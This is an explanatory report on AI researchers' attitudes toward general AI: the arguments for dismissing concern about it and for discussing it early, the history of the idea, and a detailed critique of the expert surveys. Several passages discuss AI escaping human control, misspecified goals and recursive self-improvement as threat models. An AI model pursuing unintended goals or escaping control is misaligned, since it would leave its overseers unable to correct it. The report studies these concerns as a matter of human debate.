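# Why AI researchers have tended to dismiss concern about general AI, and the case for discussing it early

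## What is the dispute about?

Since the first years of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers have disagreed about machines that could match people at thinking in general, and about whether anyone should worry about them before they exist. For decades, the usual answer among researchers was that it was too early to worry. Programs then did one thing each, with obvious gaps, and human-level machines seemed like science fiction. A smaller group of researchers and philosophers replied that the hard questions would take a long time to answer, so people should start on them well before the machines were close. By late 2026, many researchers at the leading AI companies were issuing warnings too, but the arguments on both sides are much older than those companies' systems.

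### The terms

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess is not general AI, however well it plays. A single system would come much closer if it could keep a company's books, draft its contracts and plan its research about as well as the people who do those jobs.

Beyond this rough idea, definitions vary. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compared AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth a tenth of the total score. Physical skills do not count. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores mainly show how such a definition works. *AI Must Embrace Specialization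 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and faults another popular definition for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. Two people who argue about how close general AI is may therefore be using different definitions.

Surveys of experts have used a different term. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a phrase without existing associations and chose "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A later survey, which the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in Nautilus, used a stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This report uses HLMI in the stricter sense, with the condition that the machines work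 unaided. In a hospital, for example, machines would have to do the surgery, nursing, cleaning and billing, all for less than the staff cost. A system that cannot lift a patient could therefore count as general AI but not as HLMI.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. A program that beats every human at the board game Go is superhuman only at Go. A superintelligence would outdo the best mathematicians, lawyers, generals and novelists at their work.

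Deep learning is the method behind most of the AI systems now in the news. Engineers build a neural network, which is a large set of simple calculations arranged in many layers and controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it to recognize cats, they feed it labeled photographs and measure how wrong its answers are. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Scaling means improving these networks by using more computation, data and parameters. For example, a company might keep last year's design but make the network ten times larger and train it on far more text.

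An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, but a recession would not, however deep. A world in which people survived but machines made every important decision would also qualify if nobody could ever reverse the arrangement.

### Concern now, or concern about soon?

"Near-term concern" can mean concern about something that will arrive soon, or concern that a person holds now, whenever they expect the thing to arrive. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension, for example, has a present concern about a distant event. Near-term concern about general AI has the second meaning throughout, so a person can have it whether they expect general AI next year or in the next century.

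This confusion has damaged the debate. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers on the ethics of AI used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things: how advanced the systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. They give the example of a 2016 exchange in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such machines any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not addressed Bostrom's argument, which did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret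 the dispute as a disagreement about how important and tractable the problem was at the time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

### Four claims that travel together

Etzioni's misfire was easy to make because the debate runs together four claims:

1. General AI is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. It would be dangerous, or at least very disruptive.
4. Working on it or discussing it now would help.

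A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Suppose a researcher named Ruth works on medical imaging and thinks general AI is a century away. She also thinks it would be dangerous when it came, and that a few dozen people should already be studying how to control it. She rejects only the claim that it may come soon, so she is not dismissing the concern.

Marek, who trains language models, accepts the three boldest claims on the list but still dismisses the concern. He expects general AI within five years and thinks it will radically change the economy. But he sees no point in discussing it yet, because he believes nobody can make a system safe without having it to experiment on.

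Ines, who builds robots, thinks the idea of general AI is confused. She says there is no such thing as general intelligence, in people or in machines, so there is nothing to prepare for. Real researchers have also denied that general AI can exist. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell said it was surprising that AI researchers themselves called superhuman AI impossible.

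Marek and Ines disagree about almost everything to do with the technology, but both conclude that nobody needs to spend time on general AI now. "Dismissal" here means that conclusion, whatever the reason for it. People who doubt that general AI will arrive soon are dismissing it only if they also think its distance makes present work pointless. The philosopher David Chalmers is a real-life example of Ruth's position. In *The Singularity* (2010), he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and he still urged academics to take up the subject. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, was closer to Marek. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Prunkl and Whittlestone take the remark as doubt that anyone can work productively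 on the problem.

Researchers can also prefer to work on something else without dismissing the concern. Among the commentators on Chalmers's paper, Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important subject, and Daniel Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the internet. In his reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that one topic can matter more than another without making the other unimportant. He thought that even a 1 percent chance of runaway machine intelligence within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to work on the internet and millions on the environment.

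### The three arguments

Two arguments support dismissal and one opposes it. In their barest form they go like this.

The limits objection:

1. General AI would need abilities that people have and current systems lack, such as learning steadily from new experience.
2. Deep learning has flaws that keep it from gaining those abilities, and scaling does not remove the flaws.
3. Nobody has another method in hand that would.
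4. So general AI is not in prospect, and concern about it is premature.

The far-fetched objection:

1. General AI, or serious danger from it, is either very remote or too ill-defined to study.
2. People cannot make useful progress on a problem of that kind ahead of time.
3. Attention is scarce, and the AI already in use causes harms that need it.
4. So general AI does not deserve attention now.

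The early-discussion argument:

1. General AI may come, at a date nobody can predict reliably, and it would change a great deal.
2. The questions it raises have a long lead time, which is the time people need to reach and apply an answer once they have begun work.
3. People can make progress on some of these questions before the machines exist.
4. So some people should begin now, even if general AI is probably far off.

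The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected several dozen objections of this sort, including versions of both skeptical ones. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) labels these two "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" and "Too Far", calls them similar, and replies to both that safety methods may take longer to develop than general AI will. He opposes the skeptics and likens their influence to that of climate change denial, so his catalog is a poor source for their best case. The two objections are also worth separating because different evidence bears on them. New technical results can confirm or overturn a claim about what deep learning cannot do, while whether general AI is remote, or too vague an idea to study, depends more on forecasts and definitions.

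The early-discussion argument is compatible with some of what the other two claim. Ruth could accept that deep learning has deep flaws and that no replacement is in view. She would reject only the last step of the limits objection, from "not in prospect" to "premature", because it assumes that work on a distant problem can wait.

### The questions people would be discussing

"Discussion" in this debate covers a wider range of subjects than killer robots. The long-run questions fall under five heads:

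- Control. How can people keep a system doing what they intend when it works faster than they can follow, or outperforms the people checking it?
- Work and income. If machines do most jobs for less than a living wage, how do people support themselves, and who receives what the machines produce?
- Concentration of power. Could one company or government that controlled the most capable systems dominate everyone else?
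- The moral and legal status of AI. Could an AI system have interests that matter for their own sake, and should the law treat it as property, as a person or as something new?
- Who decides. Should companies, governments or an international body settle whether to build such systems and how fast, and what say should the public have?

Some of these are partly engineering problems. Others are for legislatures, courts and voters to decide, and the two kinds may take different amounts of time to resolve.

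### A dispute from the 1950s and 1960s

A forerunner of the modern dismissal appeared long before deep learning, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by typed conversation. The paper went through a list of objections to the idea of a thinking machine, including one Turing named "Heads in the Sand": the consequences would be dreadful, so let us hope that machines cannot think. Turing judged that people seldom said this so openly but that it affected most who thought about the question, especially intellectuals, because they prize the power of thought. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate than refutation. Unlike the modern dismissal, this objection is about whether machines can think, not whether anyone should prepare for them.

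Another passage in the paper is closer to the limits objection. Turing observed that people have seen thousands of machines, each ugly, built for a narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He attributed many of those limits to the very small storage of the machines people knew.

A year later, in a BBC radio talk titled *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) warned that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. He called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought it a fair cause of anxiety. He noted that speakers on the subject customarily offered comfort by claiming that machines could never imitate some human trait, but he declined to do so.

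Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he noted that checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also argued that because machines act faster than people, people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after that understanding would have been useful. He imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His remedy was for people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines'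 performance, and for people to be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Wiener saw this as a near-term concern, even though he thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, did expect the machines soon, and on the whole he welcomed them. He guessed they would arrive in 1978. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, already touched on most of the questions listed above. He foresaw unemployment from cheap robots, wanted the United Nations to control a single advanced machine so that rival machines would not come into conflict, and accepted that machines might feel pleasure and pain.

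Three years later Good described what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers ends his quotation there, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good did not see the danger as a reason for delay, and the abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine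 early.

Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. It did not happen in 1978 or at any other time that century. According to Chalmers, Good's article was little appreciated when it appeared, and the discussion that followed took place largely outside universities, perhaps because the idea seemed so speculative.

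## Do AI researchers in fact dismiss the concern?

Much of the evidence that researchers dismissed concern about general AI consists of remarks, such as Ng's joke about Mars. Since 2012, several teams have questioned researchers more systematically. They found that many researchers see a real chance of disaster and most want more work on safety, but very few name disaster as their greatest worry. Only a minority appear to dismiss the concern altogether, and they do not all reject the same claim.

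None of these teams directly asked whether anyone should spend time on general AI now. Readers have to infer the answer from responses to narrower questions about dates, dangers and priorities, and small changes in those questions have shifted the responses by decades.

### The first polls, 2012 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, writing to 549 people in all: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, using a looser definition of the term. Among the 170 who replied, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040. On average, respondents gave about a one in three chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely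 bad for humanity.

The makeup of the sample matters because 72 of the 170 respondents came from the general AI conferences and so were already interested in the subject. The 29 respondents from the group of most cited authors were less worried, giving a median year of 2050 and an average chance of existential catastrophe of 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in the whole sample. Even so, 8 percent is surprisingly high for people who supposedly see nothing to discuss.

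Etzioni thought this sample was unrepresentative. In March 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title given for long and distinguished work in the field. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 percent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that experts did not think it was a threat to humanity.

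But Etzioni had not asked his respondents about threats. Dafoe and Russell replied that Müller and Bostrom had, and that more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad result. Etzioni's answer "more than 25 years" also covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Müller and Bostrom's typical respondent, who expected HLMI around 2040 and superintelligence within three decades after that, could easily have chosen it too. The two polls are therefore compatible, though each side used one against the other. Etzioni did find that a quarter of his respondents, a distinguished group, thought superintelligence would never come.

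Larger surveys began the same year. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the two later rounds and compares them with the first. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that HLMI would have extremely good long-run effects and a 5 percent chance of extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. A separate team asked conference authors a similar question in 2019. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and the median for the extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

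### Language researchers in 2022

A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey targeted people who had recently published at the field's main conferences, an estimated 6,323 researchers, and 327 of them took part. Of the respondents, 58 percent agreed that NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand how general AI might develop and what benefits and risks it would bring.

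Fortune (2023) misattributed this figure to "the Stanford researchers surveyed". The respondents were researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and Stanford had only included the result in an annual report on AI.

Another statement was that it is plausible that decisions made by AI could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. If 58 percent wanted general AI to be a priority and only 36 percent thought such a catastrophe plausible, then at least roughly a fifth of respondents wanted it to be a priority without thinking the catastrophe plausible. They evidently had other reasons to take the subject seriously, so a count of those who fear catastrophe will leave them out.

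### The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors

AI Impacts ran its largest survey in October 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT made AI a public issue. The 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents, to keep the questionnaire short and to test whether wording changed the answers.

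They asked 1,714 people about the timing of HLMI, now in the strict sense that covers every task. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060. Individual answers varied enormously, so 2047 is far from a consensus.

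Another 774 people were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That question should have meant nearly the same thing, but they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 38 percent gave them at least 10 percent. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The same researcher is often both hopeful and worried, so the familiar division of AI experts into enthusiasts and doomsayers describes them poorly.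 Senior and junior researchers did not give noticeably different odds of disaster, which counts against the idea that dismissal is a habit of an older generation.

The questionnaire also included a modern version of Good's 1965 argument, which says that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument about as likely to be right as wrong, but gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. This is a slower explosion than Good had in mind, but the median respondent did not dismiss the idea.

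### What worries researchers most?

A team at University College London (UCL) argued that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as oracles and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they instead asked respondents to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sent the survey to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. The paper came out in March 2026, about 20 months after the survey.

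Of the 3,718 people who gave a written answer, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent), the effect on jobs (7.1 percent) and hype (5.1 percent). The team concluded that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come from the people who use it.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that sorting the answers by hand convinced her that extinction stories misrepresent the field. She also cautions that the 3 percent figure "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it (getting it to pursue what people intend). Alignment and control was a separate category, with 4.0 percent of answers, as were advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and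 human disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer filed under safety was that general AI is approaching and "we are not ready".

Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12 percent at most, since one answer could fall into as many as three. That would be about the size of the largest single category. O'Donovan and colleagues added up the categories about how people use AI, and got nearly 25 percent, but they left the ones about advanced AI separate. Their broad finding still holds, because 12 percent is a small minority. But "only 3 percent" is the lowest of several fair counts, and it leaves out people who fear that machines will take most jobs or that a few companies will gain too much power, which are also long-run concerns about general AI.

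The AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, published its own survey in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI, and 77 percent would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue general AI directly. The first result strongly supports one premise of the limits objection, that scaling will not remove deep learning's flaws. It supports the conclusion less strongly, because a researcher can think that scaling is not enough and still expect someone to find what is missing within ten years.

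### How can 5 percent and 3 percent both be right?

Some headlines report that half of AI researchers see at least a 5 percent risk of human extinction, while others report that only 3 percent worry about it. Both can be true of the same people, because the first figure is based on how likely they think extinction is and the second on which concern they rank first.

In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, while in the UCL survey 3.4 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same group of researchers could give both results if most of the 58 percent worried more about something else. Similarly, someone who lives beside a river may think there is a 5 percent chance that a flood will one day destroy the house, yet worry more about the boiler.

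Researchers' worries followed the same order in 2023. In a survey best known for its extinction figures, Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A powerful AI system with badly set goals was not among the top five, although every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30 percent of respondents.

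The two numbers are consistent, then, but still surprising together. A 5 percent chance of killing everybody means 400 million expected deaths. A person who believed that number and acted on it would have trouble putting misinformation first. Some respondents may think the danger too distant to worry about personally, or expect others to deal with it. Others probably wrote "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, in 2022 and again in 2023, while the median for extremely good outcomes halved and the expected date of HLMI moved by more than a decade. Such a steady round number looks more like a customary way to express doubt than the result of a calculation. It is evidence that most researchers do not consider the danger absurd, but poor evidence that the danger is 5 percent.

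### How much does the wording matter?

A framing effect occurs when two questions with the same meaning get different answers. Grace and colleagues tested for framing effects in the 2023 survey and found many.

The researchers asked half the respondents when HLMI would have a given chance of existing, such as 50 percent, and asked the other half how likely it was within a given number of years, such as 20. The first group put the even-odds date 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was larger still, at about 70 years, with 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The team could not explain the difference. One possibility is that "every task" calls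 to mind a list of separate chores, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers. Writers can use the same survey to make general AI seem close or remote, depending on which date they quote.

The extinction questions had a subtler problem. One group gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second group gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that result, so the second probability cannot logically be higher than the first. Yet 51 percent of the second group gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of the first group. Chance alone could produce a four-point gap between groups of this size, but carefully worked-out estimates should have produced a gap in the other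 direction. The second group's estimates may have been higher because a vivid cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, had a more basic complaint. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had refused to take part because many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk. Such questions are leading. Someone asked for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity has to imagine it happening, and may feel that answering zero would be arrogant. AI Impacts also has a particular interest in existential risk, and critics such as the UCL team think this shaped its choice of questions.

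The complaint is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, including the medians, but it weakens the general finding less. Respondents were free to write zero, and about a third did so for at least one of the two extreme outcomes. Leading questions also cannot easily explain changes over time when the questions stay the same. The UCL team's empty box is biased too, because it asks for only one worry. That leaves out every respondent's second and third worries, which tends to make any particular fear look rare.

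Survey answers are sometimes distorted when they are reported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panelists to guess what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 had happened. The average guess was 23 percent. The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity, and corrected the text after readers objected.

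### Who does not answer?

Most of the people invited to these surveys ignored them.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies | Group approached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 549 | 31% |
| Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows | 2016 | 80 | 193 | 41% |
| Conference authors | 2019 | 524 | 2,652 | 20% |
| NLP researchers | 2022 | 327 | 6,323 (estimated size of the field) | 5% |
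| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | about 20,000 | 14% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 5,318 completed | 99,516 | 5% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5 percent finished it, and about 4 percent remained in the analysis after the team removed people who had not given consent.

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who answer think like those who don't, but it can if the subject affects who replies. Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a survey about its future, which would make the field look more worried than it is. They might instead be busier than their colleagues or more tired of the topic, which would have the opposite effect. Dietterich is a skeptic known to have refused on principle to take part, and if many other skeptics did the same, the 2023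 results overstate concern.

Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most of the groups they compared had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits that can be looked up for people who didn't reply, but those people's views on extinction remain unknown. In the worst case, if all of the roughly 17,000 researchers who didn't reply would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent, the 58 percent would shrink to about 8 percent of those invited, or some 1,570 people. That is the minimum, and the real figure is almost certainly much higher. The same caution applies to the UCL survey, where researchers with strong views about misuse or hype may have been more likely to write them down.

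Larger samples do not solve this problem. The UCL team's 4,260 responses show very precisely what its respondents think, but that precision does not help if those respondents are unusual. The 80 fellows who responded, 41 percent of those asked, may better represent their own small group. Agreement between surveys with different sponsors and different faults is more convincing than a large sample. The AI Impacts and UCL questionnaires differ in nearly every aspect of their design, yet both surveys found that researchers were optimistic overall, worried mainly about misuse and misinformation, and divided about general AI.

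### Evidence from 2026

All of these surveys are at least two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The newer evidence is patchier.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. It surveyed them between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median date for AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming it happens this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. This target is easier than HLMI because it leaves out most physical work, yet neither date is earlier than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Part of the reason may be that the panel includes many people who do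 not build AI.

These forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters did so on three standard tests of AI, including one in mathematics. A late median from such a panel is therefore weak grounds for relaxing, though the earlier study doesn't prove that 2050 is too late an estimate, because a test score is much easier to raise than the performance of a whole profession.

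Researchers' views on the speed of development may have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In 2023, only 35 percent of AI Impacts respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. In the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

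A majority for slowing or stopping would be a marked change if the three groups of respondents were alike and had been asked the same questions, but the questions certainly differed. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies, so a researcher who wants six extra months of safety testing is counted with one who wants a worldwide ban. The result is better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of how far it has moved.

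*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes university colleagues as still a bit more cautious than others about predicting the future. But the author finds that it has become very hard to name a concrete task that these colleagues would confidently say AI will remain unable to do for long. This is one person's impression, and the author attends AI safety events and so may meet an unusual set of colleagues, but it fits the direction of the surveys.

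### Which of the four claims do researchers reject?

Few reject the first claim, that general AI is possible. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that it is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. Some of those who disagreed may still think it possible, so probably fewer than 24 percent consider it impossible. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define general AI, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind. The quarter of AAAI fellows who answered "never" in 2016 were considering superintelligence, which requires much greater ability than general AI.

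At least up to 2024, surveys found far more doubt about the second claim, that general AI may come soon. Three-quarters of the AAAI's respondents did not expect scaling to produce general AI, and the 2023 forecasts put HLMI decades away on average. Those forecasts also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, so a researcher who agrees with them doubts that general AI is close but cannot rule it out.

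Researchers are split on the third claim, danger, and their views don't reduce to a simple yes or no. About a third of NLP researchers thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and well over half of AI Impacts respondents put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 percent or more. Most researchers in both groups would probably still say they expect AI to turn out well.

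Whether a person dismisses the concern depends on the fourth claim, that work or discussion now would help. Grace and colleagues approached this claim by summarizing Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Respondents could hold that view about priorities and still want some people to start now.

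In the same survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. The question defined such research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so a respondent who cared only about biased hiring software could agree. The NLP survey is a more direct test because its statement was specifically about general AI. The 42 percent who did not endorse that statement are the closest estimate of the share who dismiss the concern. That estimate is probably too high, because someone can deny that general AI should be a significant priority for language researchers and still be glad that a few people study it.

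The field's reputation for dismissing the concern may come partly from how researchers view other people's fears. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to take some version of the danger seriously but think that most other people worry about the wrong version. In an interview, they are likely to criticize other people's worries before mentioning their own.

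Researchers' views also vary with where they work and whether they consider general AI inevitable. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. By July 2026, however, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance beyond our ability to control it. Among researchers who did not consider general AI inevitable, 10 percent gave hype as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those who did. Those who considered it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, though only 5 percent named either. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

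That last combination does not fit easily into the older debate, in which the people who expected general AI were the ones who raised the alarm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a milder form of it among researchers in 2026. Some now say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they go on living much as they did before.

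## Which limits of deep learning does the objection rest on, and have they held?

The AAAI survey found wide support for the limits objection's main premise, that scaling will not remove deep learning's flaws. Critics have listed those flaws for years, often in claims specific enough to test, and later systems have provided tests of many of those claims.

A flaw supports the objection only if it meets three conditions. It has to be real, and not just a weakness of one program or one year's models. It has to persist when engineers enlarge the network or modify the system, for example by adding a tool. And the ability it rules out has to be necessary, either for general AI or for serious harm. For example, language models' inability to smell is a real flaw that more text won't fix, but a machine doesn't need a sense of smell to do a company's accounts or break into its computers.

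In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that shallow neural networks could not perform certain tasks. The proof was correct, but it applied only to shallow networks, and for decades researchers wrongly believed that deeper ones were too hard to train. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), the proof convinced two generations of researchers to largely avoid neural networks.

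### A network that could copy only even numbers

Many different rules can usually match the same training examples, and a network may learn one that its engineers did not have in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, illustrated this with experiments he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy numbers, so that 12 in should give 12 out. Each number went in as binary digits and came out the same way, and every training example was an even number. With four digits, the results look like this:

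| Number | Digits in | In the training set? | Digits out | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1100 | Yes | 1100 | 12 |
| 14 | 1110 | No | 1110 | 14 |
| 15 | 1111 | No | 1110 | 14 |

The networks copied the even numbers they had trained on and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was 0 in every training example, and the networks learned to always output 0 there. Because the last input was never 1, training could not connect it to the last output. "Copy the number" and "copy the number but end in 0" fit the examples equally well. Adding more units or layers made no difference.

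Marcus concluded that networks could interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. He gave this as his main reason for thinking general AI would need other methods.

The experiment is sound and exposed a real flaw. But a person who sees only even numbers being copied guesses the simple rule partly because she has copied thousands of other things. Engineers can give a network something like that advantage by training it on so much material that few cases fall outside it. Marcus considered this remedy and thought it more useful for images than for language. Companies have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text, including many examples of odd numbers. This may only have reduced how often the models need to extrapolate in Marcus's sense, without teaching them to do it.

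### Transfer and abstraction

By 2018 researchers had found similar failures in much larger systems. DeepMind had trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely shared video claimed that the system had realized it should dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that it had no concept of a wall or a tunnel. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle, a successor to that system failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found similar brittleness in 16 networks that answered questions about passages of text. When they added irrelevant sentences to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. Marcus took such failures as evidence that networks had not formed the abstract concepts they needed to transfer what they learned to slightly different situations.

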